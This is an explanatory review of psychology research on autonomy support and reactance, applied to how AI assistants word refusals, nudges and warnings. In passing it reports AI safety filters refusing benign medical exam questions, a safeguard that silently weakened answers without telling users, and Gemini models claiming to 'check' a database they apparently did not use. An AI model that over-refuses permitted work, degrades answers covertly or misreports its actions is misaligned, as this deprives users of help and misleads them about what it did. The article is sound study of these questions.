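# Should AI refusals and nudges explain themselves? The evidence on autonomy support

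## What refusals, nudges and autonomy support are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests, but they also refuse some, issue warnings, set defaults and argue for conclusions. All of these affect what a person does next. Psychologists use the term "autonomy support" for influencing someone by giving honest reasons, acknowledging their view and leaving them real choices.

Suppose a person asks the assistant in a fitness app for a plan to lose ten kilograms in three weeks. The assistant declines and suggests a slower plan, with the "start" box already ticked. What should it explain to this person? It could admit that it is holding something back, say why, or mention that somebody chose to tick the box in advance, and it could do any of these without the others. The person may also want to know who made these decisions, such as the app's owner or the company that trained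 the model.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated checks flag certain requests to Opus 5, such as requests to write software exploits, and the app then reruns them on a less capable model. The app notifies the user of the switch and keeps the weaker model selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. Under Anthropic's rule for what Claude itself should disclose, as thezvi restates it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be open about the fact that it isn't helping but may keep its reasons to itself where that seems prudent.

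### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal is a response that withholds all or part of what someone asked for. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. That is a sensible starting point, but an honest explanation also has to say what caused the refusal. There are at least five possible causes, and a model can report some of them much better than others.

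The familiar kind of refusal comes from training. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline, and it then declines similar ones without consulting a list of rules. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested how accurately four models predict their own refusals. Each model predicted whether it would refuse 300 requests, each in several wordings, and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Newer models may do better, but predicting a refusal is easier than explaining one, because a model can predict a refusal without identifying its cause.

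Refusals can also come from a separate safety filter. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect certain requests and harmful outputs. When one fires, the main model may not produce any text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers then receive an empty message with a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, both of which can be blank. Benign work can trigger most of the categories. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports such blocks on medical exam questions. The model refused 17.4% of one licensing-style exam. On a harder specialist exam, 266 of its 305 refusals contained no text. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that the model was already answering when the filter stopped it.

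A model cannot see how a filter reached a decision. If the user later asks why it refused, the model can only guess, unless the developer adds the filter's category to the conversation. Some safeguards give the user even less information. Fortune (2026) reported that one in Claude Fable 5 weakened answers about frontier AI development without notifying the user.

A refusal or nudge can also come from an operator, a business that builds products on someone else's model. Operators can write instructions that the user never sees, such as telling a bank's assistant not to discuss rival banks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed root rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI concedes that users may not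 be aware of the developer's messages. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, likewise treat operators and users as separate "principals", parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. When an operator's instruction causes a refusal or nudge, the model has good access to the cause because the instruction is in the text it is processing, but it may not be allowed to repeat the instruction to the user.

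A model may also refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge. It has no phone number to give for a fictional person, and it may withhold a real person's number on privacy grounds, yet the two replies can read almost the same. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of matched requests like these and compared the internal activity of three small models and a retrained version of each. The internal signatures of the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. Signals specific to ignorance or to policy emerged mainly in the later layers. The models therefore seem to represent their grounds for refusing to some extent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants models to state those grounds truthfully.

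The stated reason may not track that signal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models often, but not consistently, cited an event's date as the reason for declining a question. When verifying a claim, Gemini models often wrote that they would "check" a database that, as far as the researchers could tell, they were not using.

The clearest case is technical inability, such as when the model cannot open a file or has no tool for sending an email. A model's input usually shows which tools it has, and OpenAI wants its assistant to say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its capabilities.

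The reasons users are given for refusals vary less than these causes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, lack of capacity, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the request. Most models tended to cite the last. In 2% of cases, a filter blocked the request, so there was no reply to sort. An ethical reason places the fault with the person asking, rather than with the company as a policy reason does. That may well be apt for plainly harmful prompts, but an ethical reason is false if the model refused because of an operator's commercial instruction.

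### Nudges, warnings, recommendations and persuasion

A nudge changes how options appear in a way that alters what people choose, without banning anything or attaching a significant incentive. The ticked box in the fitness app and the menu that stays on the weaker Claude model are both nudges. A warning is a statement that an action carries a risk, and it leaves the action open, as when the assistant writes that losing weight this fast can cause gallstones. A recommendation identifies one option as best for a particular person, such as swimming over running for someone with a bad knee. Persuasion is an attempt to change what somebody believes or wants, as when the assistant argues that crash diets rarely last.

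One reply can do all of this at once, but each case calls for a different explanation. A warning normally includes its reason, but a default does not, and a person who never notices the ticked box cannot ask about it. Covert steering is influence that works partly because the person does not know about it or its aim. A recommendation can be covert steering just as easily as a default can, if a sponsor paid for it and the assistant does not disclose the payment. Philosophers disagree about which influences count as manipulation.

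### Two theories of pressure and choice

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which describes what it takes for people to act for reasons of their own. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) defines autonomy as "an inner endorsement of one's actions". It gives the example of a patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. The patient acts intentionally, but not autonomously until the suggestion makes sense to them as their own solution. The same applies to a user who defers to an assistant. People can still take advice autonomously, because autonomy in this sense is different from independence. *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains* (Deci and Ryan, 2008) points out that people can rely on others willingly, and that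 they can insist on acting alone because they feel they should.

People support someone's autonomy when they encourage them to make their own choices, and are controlling when they press for a particular outcome. A small change in wording can make the same event supportive or controlling. In one experiment described in the 1987 review, college students received $3 for doing well at puzzles. Those told they had done well "just as you should" later showed less motivation to do puzzles for their own sake than those told only that they had done well.

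Another experiment comes closer to a refusal. Koestner and colleagues (1984) required six- and seven-year-olds to be neat while painting. The children's interest in painting dropped when the adults used controlling words. When the adults avoided such words and acknowledged that the children might not feel like being neat, interest held up as well as in a group with no limits, so a limit need not feel controlling. The study cannot show whether the wording or the acknowledgement helped, because it changed both together. Its findings about young children painting also may not apply to adults using software.

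Deci and Ryan also describe how an outside rule becomes a person's own, a process they call internalisation. Suppose a company forbids its staff to paste customer records into a chatbot. One employee obeys because the software logs what everyone does, which is external pressure. A second obeys because breaking the rule would bring guilt or shame. Deci and Ryan call this introjection, meaning that the person has taken in the pressure without accepting the rule. A third has come to think that customers' privacy matters (identification), and for a fourth that belief fits with everything else they value (integration). Deci and Ryan count the first two as controlled and the last two as autonomous. All four employees comply, so a record of compliance would not tell them apart. An assistant that shames people out of a request may get only compliance driven by guilt.

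In reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people believe they are free to do certain things, and when something threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they are often motivated to restore it. This motivation is called reactance, and researchers usually measure it as anger together with counterarguing. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), people may respond by doing the forbidden thing, which Brehm called a boomerang effect, by encouraging others to do it, or by turning against whoever made the threat. The paper's example of a boomerang is underage American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. The theory distinguishes eliminating a freedom, which makes the act impossible, from threatening it. An assistant's refusal is usually only a threat, because the person can rephrase the request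 or look elsewhere.

The two theories overlap. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, treat reactance as serving the need for autonomy, and argue that people resist less when someone offers them another route to the same goal. The fitness app's slower plan offers such a route to someone who wants to lose weight, but not to someone who wants to lose it before a wedding in three weeks.

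The theories disagree about what a choice is. Brehm uses the word for a decision among options. Deci and Ryan reject that usage and apply the word only to action that the person stands behind, so someone can act autonomously with only one option, and having ten doesn't prevent someone from feeling pushed. Reactance concerns only freedoms that people know they have. A pre-ticked box that nobody notices will provoke no reactance, but it doesn't support autonomy either. So an experiment in which a message made nobody angry doesn't show that the message left people's judgment intact.

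### What the studies measure

Most of the evidence comes as effect sizes. Imagine two queues of 50 people waiting for the same late bus. One queue hears only that the bus is late, and the other also hears why. Everyone then rates their annoyance from 0 to 100. The average is 60 in the first queue and 50 in the second, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 20 in both. The effect size d divides the difference by the spread:

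d = (60 − 50) / 20 = 0.5

If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people who heard the reason are less annoyed than the average person who did not. A d of 0.2 is commonly called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The measure g is d corrected for small samples; with ten people in each queue, it would be 0.48. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things move together. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), which is 0.24 here.

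A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies of one question, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Deci and Ryan cite one from 1999, by which time more than 100 published experiments had examined how rewards affect people's interest in activities they already enjoy. Overall, rewards reduced that interest. Averages like this tend to overstate effects because studies with clear results are published more easily than studies that found nothing, a problem called publication bias. One warning sign is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones.

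The outcome a study measures also matters. A study can measure whether people liked a message, followed it, or decided well, meaning that they understood their options and chose in line with what they care about. The person in the fitness app might find the refusal polite, accept the slower plan, and still not know how fast is too fast. Another person might resent the refusal and ignore the plan but remember the point about gallstones.

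Measures that should agree can be only moderately correlated. Deci and Ryan report two studies that compared what people said about an activity with a behavioural measure of their motivation for it. The correlations were .42 and .44, so each measure explained only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Compliance and the ability to decide can differ even more. In a 1982 experiment from the same review, researchers asked people to teach others to solve spatial puzzles and told some of these teachers that they were responsible for their students reaching a high standard. The pressured teachers talked about three times as much, used more words like "should" and "must", and gave away the solutions. Their students assembled twice as many puzzles as the other teachers' students but solved only a fifth as many on their own, so a count of finished puzzles would have wrongly ranked the pressured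 teachers higher.

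## Deciding whether and how to give a reason

Most research on giving reasons starts from the problem of getting people to do dull things willingly, such as grammar drills at school or the fitness app's slower plan. The usual remedy is a rationale, a stated reason why the request makes sense. An experiment from the 1990s tested whether a rationale only gets people to comply or brings them to see the point for themselves.

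### Supporting people through a dull task

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, had university students watch a computer screen and press a key whenever a dot of light appeared. The researchers varied whether students heard a meaningful reason for the task beforehand, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it might be boring, and whether the experimenter used inviting or pressing language. The researchers call the inviting language "conveying choice", although only the wording changed and the students still had just one task.

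The students then had a free-choice period, in which nobody required them to continue. The researchers measured internalisation by persistence during this period, reasoning that people who keep going unasked have made the task's value their own.

*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Deci and colleagues in which students who received more of the three supports felt more choice, saw more value in the task and persisted more. A minority of the students with little support also persisted, but their persistence was unrelated to how they felt about the task or whether they thought it worthwhile. Deci and colleagues concluded that these students had only introjected the task, carrying on out of duty, while the well-supported students had integrated it.

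The evidence for this difference in kind is indirect. The researchers inferred the inner pressure from the lack of a connection between students' persistence and their feelings, and some students may have carried on out of politeness. Still, the method would also work well for software. The makers of the fitness app could check whether people stick to the slower plan after the reminders stop, and whether the people who stick to it are the ones who think it sensible.

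Reeve and colleagues (2002) gave college students an uninteresting language lesson. Unlike a control group, one group heard a reason for the lesson, given in inviting language that acknowledged it might bore them. These students found the lesson more relevant and felt more autonomous. Students who saw the lesson as more important to them also put in more effort, though the effort may have made it seem more important. Vansteenkiste and colleagues contrast this kind of reason with a controlling one, such as telling students to pay attention because it will help them pass the test. That reason may be true, but it only reminds students of a pressure they were already under.

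Both experiments combined the reason with other kinds of support. Jang (2008) isolated it by giving some students a reason before a statistics class and others none. The reason protected students against the decline in engagement seen in the control group as the class went on, and those students also showed better conceptual learning. This is some of the best evidence that a reason can improve understanding as well as cooperation.

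In a survey by Patall and colleagues (2013), high-school students whose teachers gave more reasons valued their coursework more, even after the researchers accounted for other supportive habits such as offering choices and asking for opinions. After the same adjustment, however, giving reasons was no longer linked to students' sense of autonomy. A reason may therefore show people why a task is worth doing, while their sense of acting freely depends more on the rest of the conversation.

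### What a reason changes, and by how much

Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) pooled 23 experiments that compared people given a reason with people given none. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022), a review of 60 meta-analyses on self-determination theory, reports the average effects as correlations. The table adds the equivalent d and the share of people given a reason who score above the average person given none, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A share of 50% would mean no effect.

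| Outcome | r | d | Share above the average person without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy | .20 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Value placed on the task | .16 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Engagement | .10 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Performance | .08 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Sense of competence | −.10 | −0.20 | 42% |

Reasons had more effect on how people felt about a task than on how well they did it. Health programmes built on the same theory also affected feelings more than behaviour. In a meta-analysis by Gillison and colleagues (2019), these programmes raised people's sense that others supported their autonomy (r = .39) more than they raised autonomous motivation (.20). Sheeran and colleagues (2020) pooled randomised trials and found an average effect on behaviour of .11, with .08 for quitting smoking. A company testing its explanations would probably get more favourable results by asking users how respected they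 felt than by looking at what they did next.

Some of the findings don't fit the theory well. On average, rationales had no effect on people's sense of connection with others or on their autonomous motivation, which internalisation should increase. They also slightly lowered people's sense of competence. Vansteenkiste and colleagues caution that only a few of the experiments measured some of these outcomes, including competence. If the drop is real, it may be because hearing why a task matters makes doing it badly seem worse, or because people take an explanation as a sign that the speaker thinks they need one. Either would be a concern for an assistant that explains its advice, since people who feel less capable may defer to it more.

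The effects also varied around these averages, depending on the reason and the task. Giving a reason increased engagement and how much people valued the task more when the task was uninteresting. It also increased engagement more, and tended to increase performance more, when the speaker acknowledged that the person might dislike the task. Reasons that appealed to people's own goals worked better than controlling ones, including for autonomous motivation. Benefits were larger in samples with more women, but Ryan and colleagues do not explain why.

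By the traditional benchmarks, these effects are all small or between small and medium. Ryan and colleagues argue that those benchmarks are too strict, because the average effect in psychology is about r = .21. By that standard, giving a reason has a typical effect on people's sense of autonomy and a below-average effect on the other outcomes.

### What makes a reason a good one

Vansteenkiste and colleagues propose a model of when a reason leads people to internalise a task. The person has to see the task as relevant to themselves, which should improve engagement, learning and well-being. They list five conditions that make this more likely, though the evidence for them varies a good deal.

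The reason should be specific. In one experiment, students in a physical education class heard that a new activity, tae bo, was "important for their future". They were more motivated by guilt and anxiety than a control group was, but did not come to value the activity for themselves. A vague reason can apparently pressure people without giving them useful information.

A reason should also appeal to what the theory calls intrinsic goals, such as health, personal development or helping a community, rather than extrinsic ones such as money, looks or status. Researchers asked 11- and 12-year-olds, some of them obese, to read a text, telling some that the topic mattered for their health and others that it mattered for their appearance. The health group became more involved and understood the text better, and this advantage was still there four weeks later, though they did no better at rote recall.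 In another experiment, students who were told that recycling would both save money and help the community did worse than those told only about the community, so adding a second reason can weaken the first.

The reason should tell people something new. Explanations often repeat what people already know, which can irritate them. This condition is plausible, but no study had tested it directly when the model appeared.

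The reason should also come with empathy and inviting language, as it did in the experiment with the dots of light. Savard and colleagues (2013) tested a similar combination outside the laboratory with teenage girls who had emotional and behavioural problems and were attending a tedious workshop on social problem-solving. Girls randomly assigned to a version with reasons, choice and empathy found the workshop more valuable, felt less frustrated and rated the instructor as more competent than the other girls did.

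Finally, people benefit from working out some of the reason themselves. Canning and Harackiewicz (2015) compared giving students reasons for a maths task with having them generate their own. Students with little confidence benefited most from a combination of the two, perhaps because the supplied reasons gave them somewhere to start. Vansteenkiste and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the person's view first and then adding whatever that person doesn't know.

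These conditions sometimes conflict. Under the model, the speaker should start from the listener's perspective but also favour intrinsic goals. If someone wants to lose weight to look good in their wedding photos, an assistant that talks only about health is replacing their goal with another. The experiments suggest that talking about health may motivate people better, but supporting autonomy also means taking their actual goal seriously.

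None of the five conditions requires the reason to be true, which is a bigger omission. Suppose the fitness app's owner forbids fast plans because of its insurance terms, and the assistant tells the user that the rule is meant to protect her gallbladder. That explanation is specific, concerns her health, may be new to her and can be given with empathy. But it hides the real aim, which makes it covert steering. Under the model, teachers are discouraged from saying that the curriculum is imposed on them too, because students rarely find such a reason meaningful. But an assistant following someone else's rule may have no other honest reason to give.

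A checklist for a good reason should therefore begin with whether the reason is true. The examples below use the fitness app. The calorie figure is based on the common rule of thumb that a kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 calories.

| Check | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the real reason? | "This limit is for your health", when the insurer set it | "The company behind this app only allows slower plans" |
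| Is it specific? | "Losing weight that fast is a bad idea" | "You would have to run about 3,700 calories short every day, which is more than most people burn" |
| Does it connect with something the person values? | "Slower plans are our most popular" | "You would have more energy for the wedding itself" |
| Is it new to them? | "Dieting takes willpower" | "Losing weight quickly can cause gallstones" |
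| Does it acknowledge their view? | "You have to be realistic" | "Three weeks is very little time, so I see why you want a faster plan" |
| Does it build on their own thinking? | A lecture before any question | "What happened the last time you tried a strict diet?" |

A reply that worked through the whole table would be tiresome. The checks on truth and specificity apply to every reason, while the others matter more when the person is reluctant or the task is dull. Sometimes it is best to give no reason, because the person already knows it or is happy to do what the assistant suggests. This is rarely the case with refusals, since users usually cannot see what caused them.

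### Whether any "because" will do

A famous experiment seems to suggest that reasons don't need this much care. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters approach people at a photocopier and ask to use it first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The researchers called this last kind of reason "placebic" information, by analogy with a placebo.

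When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason, 14 of 15 with the empty reason and 15 of 16 with the real one. With twenty pages, 6 of 25 agreed without a reason, 6 of 25 with the empty reason and 10 of 24 with the real one. The empty reason stopped working once the favour was large enough for people to think about. Popular retellings often leave out the twenty-page result and conclude that the word "because" is enough.

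These groups are small. The well-known effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the reason made no difference. The statistical evidence that the real reason helped in the twenty-page condition is even weaker.

Later work also found that people do listen to the content of a reason. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports four studies using the same kind of request, three of them at photocopiers. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the asker's control than when it was not. If people were responding only to the word "because", the kind of reason should have made no difference.

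Assistants can easily produce placebic reasons, which have the form of an explanation but no content, such as "I can't help with this because it isn't something I can assist with." The photocopier evidence suggests that a user might accept such a reason for a trivial request but would probably notice the lack of content when the request mattered. Even when users accept it, the reason gives them nothing to base a decision on. Reasons with real content also carry a risk, because they can make wrong advice more convincing.

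### How far to trust the evidence

The literature behind these findings is very large, but much of it cannot show cause and effect. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024), in *Need Support and Need Thwarting*, combined 8,693 correlations from 637 samples, covering almost 389,000 students. Students with supportive teachers performed better, were more engaged and felt better. The support may cause these outcomes, but students who are already doing well may also be easier to support. Howard and colleagues also question how much each kind of support adds to the others, since researchers have trouble separating them.

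Ryan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Most of the 60 meta-analyses they review rely on data from a single point in time, and results often vary widely from study to study. They did not preregister their review (publish their plan before starting), and they began their search with their own files and the theory's website. Richard Ryan, the lead author, is one of the theory's founders. All this may affect which numbers get attention, though it doesn't make them wrong. In their summary for education, they write that students who receive meaningful rationales perform better and report better experiences, but they omit the drop in perceived competence that they report a few pages earlier.

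The review also includes results that do not fit the theory. In an unpublished dissertation, Osbaldiston (2005) rated programmes that encourage environmentally friendly behaviour by whether they relied on incentives, guilt or the value of the behaviour. The ratings did not predict outcomes, although the theory predicts that appeals to value will work best.

Patall and colleagues (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that having a choice modestly increased people's interest in an activity (r = .15) but barely affected what they learned afterwards (.05). Choices with no bearing on the activity, such as the colour of a pen, increased interest most. Patall and colleagues suggest that these choices let people express who they are. One concern for software design is that an app could make people feel more autonomous by letting them pick a colour theme while it makes every important decision for them.

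Even a meta-analysis of experiments can mislead. Deci and colleagues wrote their 1999 meta-analysis on rewards in response to an earlier one, in which another team had reviewed much the same experiments and called the loss of interest a myth. When Deci's team rechecked the earlier team's data, they found missing results, misclassified conditions and miscopied numbers. Their opponents still disagreed with the theory but did not dispute the errors.

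The most serious warning comes from research on learning physical skills. Many small studies had reported that people learn a movement better when they control part of the practice, for instance by choosing when to receive feedback. The average benefit in the published studies was g = 0.54. In *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated...*, McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these studies with 36 statistical models, each with different assumptions about whether there was a real effect and how results were selected for publication, and gave more weight to the models that fitted the data better. The estimated benefit fell to d = 0.034, with a plausible range from 0 to about 0.25.

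McKay and colleagues also estimated the studies' average statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. It was 6%, barely above the 5% chance of getting a significant result when there is no effect. Yet 48% of the studies reported significant results, which points to heavy publication bias. Four preregistered studies with relatively large samples found no benefit. In one of them, 100 people who chose when to get feedback while practising tossing a bean bag with their weaker arm learned no better than another 100 who had no such choice.

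These studies tested choice during physical practice, so they do not show that reasons are useless. McKay and colleagues add that a very small benefit of choice remains possible. But the research on reasons belongs to the same broad tradition, and its effects are smaller to begin with. If the true effect of a reason on performance is d = 0.16, an experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the effect on people's sense of autonomy would take about 95 per group. The effect on autonomy is therefore the safer finding, and the benefit to performance could plausibly be close to zero. AI companies have enough users to run much larger experiments than most psychologists can.

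### From dull tasks to refusals

In nearly all these experiments, researchers ask people to do something they would rather not do, whereas a refusal denies people something they want. Learning why a statistics class is useful gives a student a reason to pay attention, but learning why an assistant won't write a three-week crash diet still leaves the user without the diet. The reason for a refusal has to justify that loss, and the finding that reasons help most with boring tasks doesn't show whether it can.

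The children in the 1984 painting experiment kept their interest despite a rule about neatness, but they could still paint. Research on parents' prohibitions is closer to the case of an AI refusal. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe several studies in which teenagers rated how their parents introduced prohibitions. Teenagers who said their parents gave sensible reasons and respected their point of view were more likely to accept the rules. Over the following year, they also came to identify with the rules more strongly and were less defiant. The pattern was similar for moral issues and for friendships, where teenagers might be expected to resent interference most.

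A study at a Canadian telecommunications company found something similar for unwelcome changes at work. Employees who felt that the company had explained, in a supportive way, why a reorganisation was necessary accepted it more readily 13 months later.

None of these studies assigned people to hear a reason or not. Teenagers who get on well with their parents may both remember the reasons more kindly and follow the rules more willingly. Parents and employers also have years to build trust and usually have some power to enforce what they say. An AI assistant may have a single exchange with someone who can switch to another chatbot in seconds. Experiments on how people react to explained AI refusals are therefore better evidence on this point than any classroom study.

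Such experiments could use the free-choice period. After the assistant declines to write the crash diet, researchers could leave the person alone with a search engine and see whether they look for one anyway. The researchers would also need to ask what the person had understood, since someone who had weighed the risk might still look for one.

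## Wording advice and warnings without provoking resistance

Forceful wording annoys readers fairly reliably but has much less effect on what they intend to do. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with health messages.

### From "you must" to a rejected message

Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, lists typical controlling phrases from these experiments, such as "you must", "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial". Reactance theory predicts that people who read such phrases will feel that the message threatens their freedom to choose, become angry, argue back silently, and end up less persuaded than they would be by a milder message.

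For decades, nobody measured reactance itself. Brehm thought it could not be measured directly, so researchers often inferred it from a message's failure, which made the theory hard to refute. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured reactance in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, and many later studies have used their measures.

To measure the threat to freedom, the researchers asked people how far they agreed with four statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." To measure anger, they asked people to rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. To measure counterarguing, they asked people to write down whatever had gone through their minds while reading. Assistants then split the answers into single thoughts, removed feelings and irrelevant remarks, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. Studies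 usually measure persuasion by having people rate their attitudes or intentions.

Researchers need to measure threat separately because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. Dillard and Shen compared four models of reactance, and in the one that fitted best, anger and negative thoughts were parts of a single reaction. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies reached the same conclusion.

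Counting negative thoughts doesn't distinguish stubborn objections from good ones. Someone who reads "you must floss every day" and thinks "my dentist told me to wait until my gums heal" would be scored as showing reactance. When gentler wording lowers the score, people may be calmer, or they may be examining the advice less closely.

A small experiment from the pandemic shows the whole process at work. For *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated read a post that appeared to come from a US health agency. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible", and others read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" Without a joke in the post, the forceful version raised the sense of threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of threat went with 0.47 units more reactance, and each unit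 of reactance with an attitude to the vaccine that was 0.54 points less favourable. Multiplying the three gives the effect of the wording along this route:

0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) ≈ −0.24 points

The researchers randomly assigned only the wording. They measured threat, reactance and attitude in the same survey, so people who already disliked the vaccine may have found the post more irritating. In that case, the last number would overstate the effect of reactance.

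Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested the order of the steps with 955 people and found that threat followed by reactance fitted the data better than the logical alternatives. They measured reactance in people who were asked to give advice. When a request was vague and these people thought the person asking could have controlled the problem, they felt more threatened and more reactant, and gave worse advice. The study therefore supports the theory's account of the process, but doesn't show how people react to receiving advice, whether from an AI assistant or anyone else.

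### What forceful wording costs

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) combined 33 studies. Compared with milder wording, controlling language increased anger (r = .21), negative thoughts (r = .17) and reactance overall (r = .20). The effect on anger is equivalent to a d of about 0.43, so roughly two-thirds of the people who read the controlling message would be angrier than the average reader of the milder one. People were less persuaded the angrier they were (r = −.23) and the more negative thoughts they had (r = −.18).

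Li and Shi also compared gain-framed warnings, which describe the benefit of heeding them ("you'll have more energy at the wedding if you slow down"), with loss-framed ones, which describe the harm of ignoring them ("you'll be exhausted at the wedding if you don't"). Framing made no significant difference to anger (r = −.03), negative thoughts (−.01) or reactance (−.02), though far fewer studies had tested it. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. An assistant can therefore choose whichever frame describes the risk more accurately, without worrying much about resistance.

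*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of personal health messages, with 10,658 participants, and broadly confirmed each step of the process. The results varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but fairly weak. Ma's team also listed the features that made messages threatening, including commands, absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. The number of such features in a message did not predict how threatened people felt. Many experiments used several at once, so it is not yet clear which has the strongest effect.

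Multiplying two of Li and Shi's averages gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses by making people angry:

.21 × (−.23) ≈ −.05

This estimate assumes that anger causes people to reject a message, but people may instead get angry because they already disagree with it. It also combines averages from different sets of studies, which may cover different kinds of people and messages. And it leaves out effects that don't involve anger, such as forceful wording making a risk seem more serious, which would increase persuasion. Adding the effect through negative thoughts (.17 × −.18 ≈ −.03) would count much of the same reaction twice, because anger and negative thoughts overlap.

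If the estimate is right, forceful wording makes a warning less persuasive by a d of about 0.1. If a mild warning persuaded half of its readers, a forceful version would persuade about 46%. If the mild warning persuaded only 5%, the forceful one would persuade about 4%. Nobody could detect such a difference in a single conversation, but over a million warnings, about 39,000 fewer people would be persuaded in the first case and 9,000 fewer in the second. That is a loss only if the warnings are right. Safety systems sometimes flag harmless plans, and people are better off resisting those warnings.

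Resistance can make a message less persuasive without causing a boomerang, which is a shift away from what the message advocates. Bessarabova found a boomerang in a dissertation experiment, where highly threatening messages had this effect on both attitudes and intentions. But boomerangs don't seem to be the usual outcome. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled studies of messages about scientists' agreement on climate change. It concluded that the messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence of backfire overall.

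### A test in 89 countries

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Legate, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest direct comparison of supportive and controlling wording. Early in the pandemic, it randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a supportive message about social distancing, a controlling one, or no message. The supportive message acknowledged how hard distancing was, explained why it slowed the virus and gave people a sense of choice within practical limits. The controlling message gave similar information but added shame, pressure and words such as "should" and "must".

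The table shows the average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Controlling message | Supportive message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings of defiance | 2.79 | 2.54 | 2.79 |
| Distancing out of guilt or fear of disapproval | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.34 |
| Distancing because it matters to them | 6.01 | 6.09 | 5.96 |
| Intention to distance over the next week | 5.54 | 5.56 | 5.60 |

With so many participants, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so the researchers decided in advance to disregard any effect not clearly larger than d = 0.05. Two predicted differences met this standard. The supportive message left people less defiant than the controlling one, and the controlling message increased motivation based on guilt and fear compared with no message. The supportive message seems to have increased that kind of motivation too, since the average in that group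 was also well above the no-message group's.

Neither message changed what people intended to do over the next week or the next six months. Legate and colleagues suggest this was because most participants were already keeping their distance, many had seen hundreds of similar messages, and the one they read in the study took only about two minutes. The study also can't show which part of the supportive message reduced defiance, because it tested the acknowledgement, the reason and the wording together.

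The data also allow a rough check on whether less defiance leads to more compliance. The supportive message lowered defiance slightly compared with the controlling one (r = .064), and less defiant people intended to keep distancing for longer (r = .41). If defiance itself made people plan to distance for less time, the supportive message should have raised six-month intentions by about r = .026 (.064 × .41). Instead, intentions were lower by .010. Defiance and weak intentions probably share causes, such as doubts about the rules, that a change of wording does not remove.

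The messages had larger effects on people who were newer to the rules. Among 1,981 participants who took part within a month of their country introducing restrictions, the gap in defiance between the two messages was 0.74 points instead of 0.25, and the controlling message left people more defiant than no message at all. This analysis was exploratory, and intentions again did not differ, but it suggests that wording may matter more in an assistant's first warning about something than in later ones.

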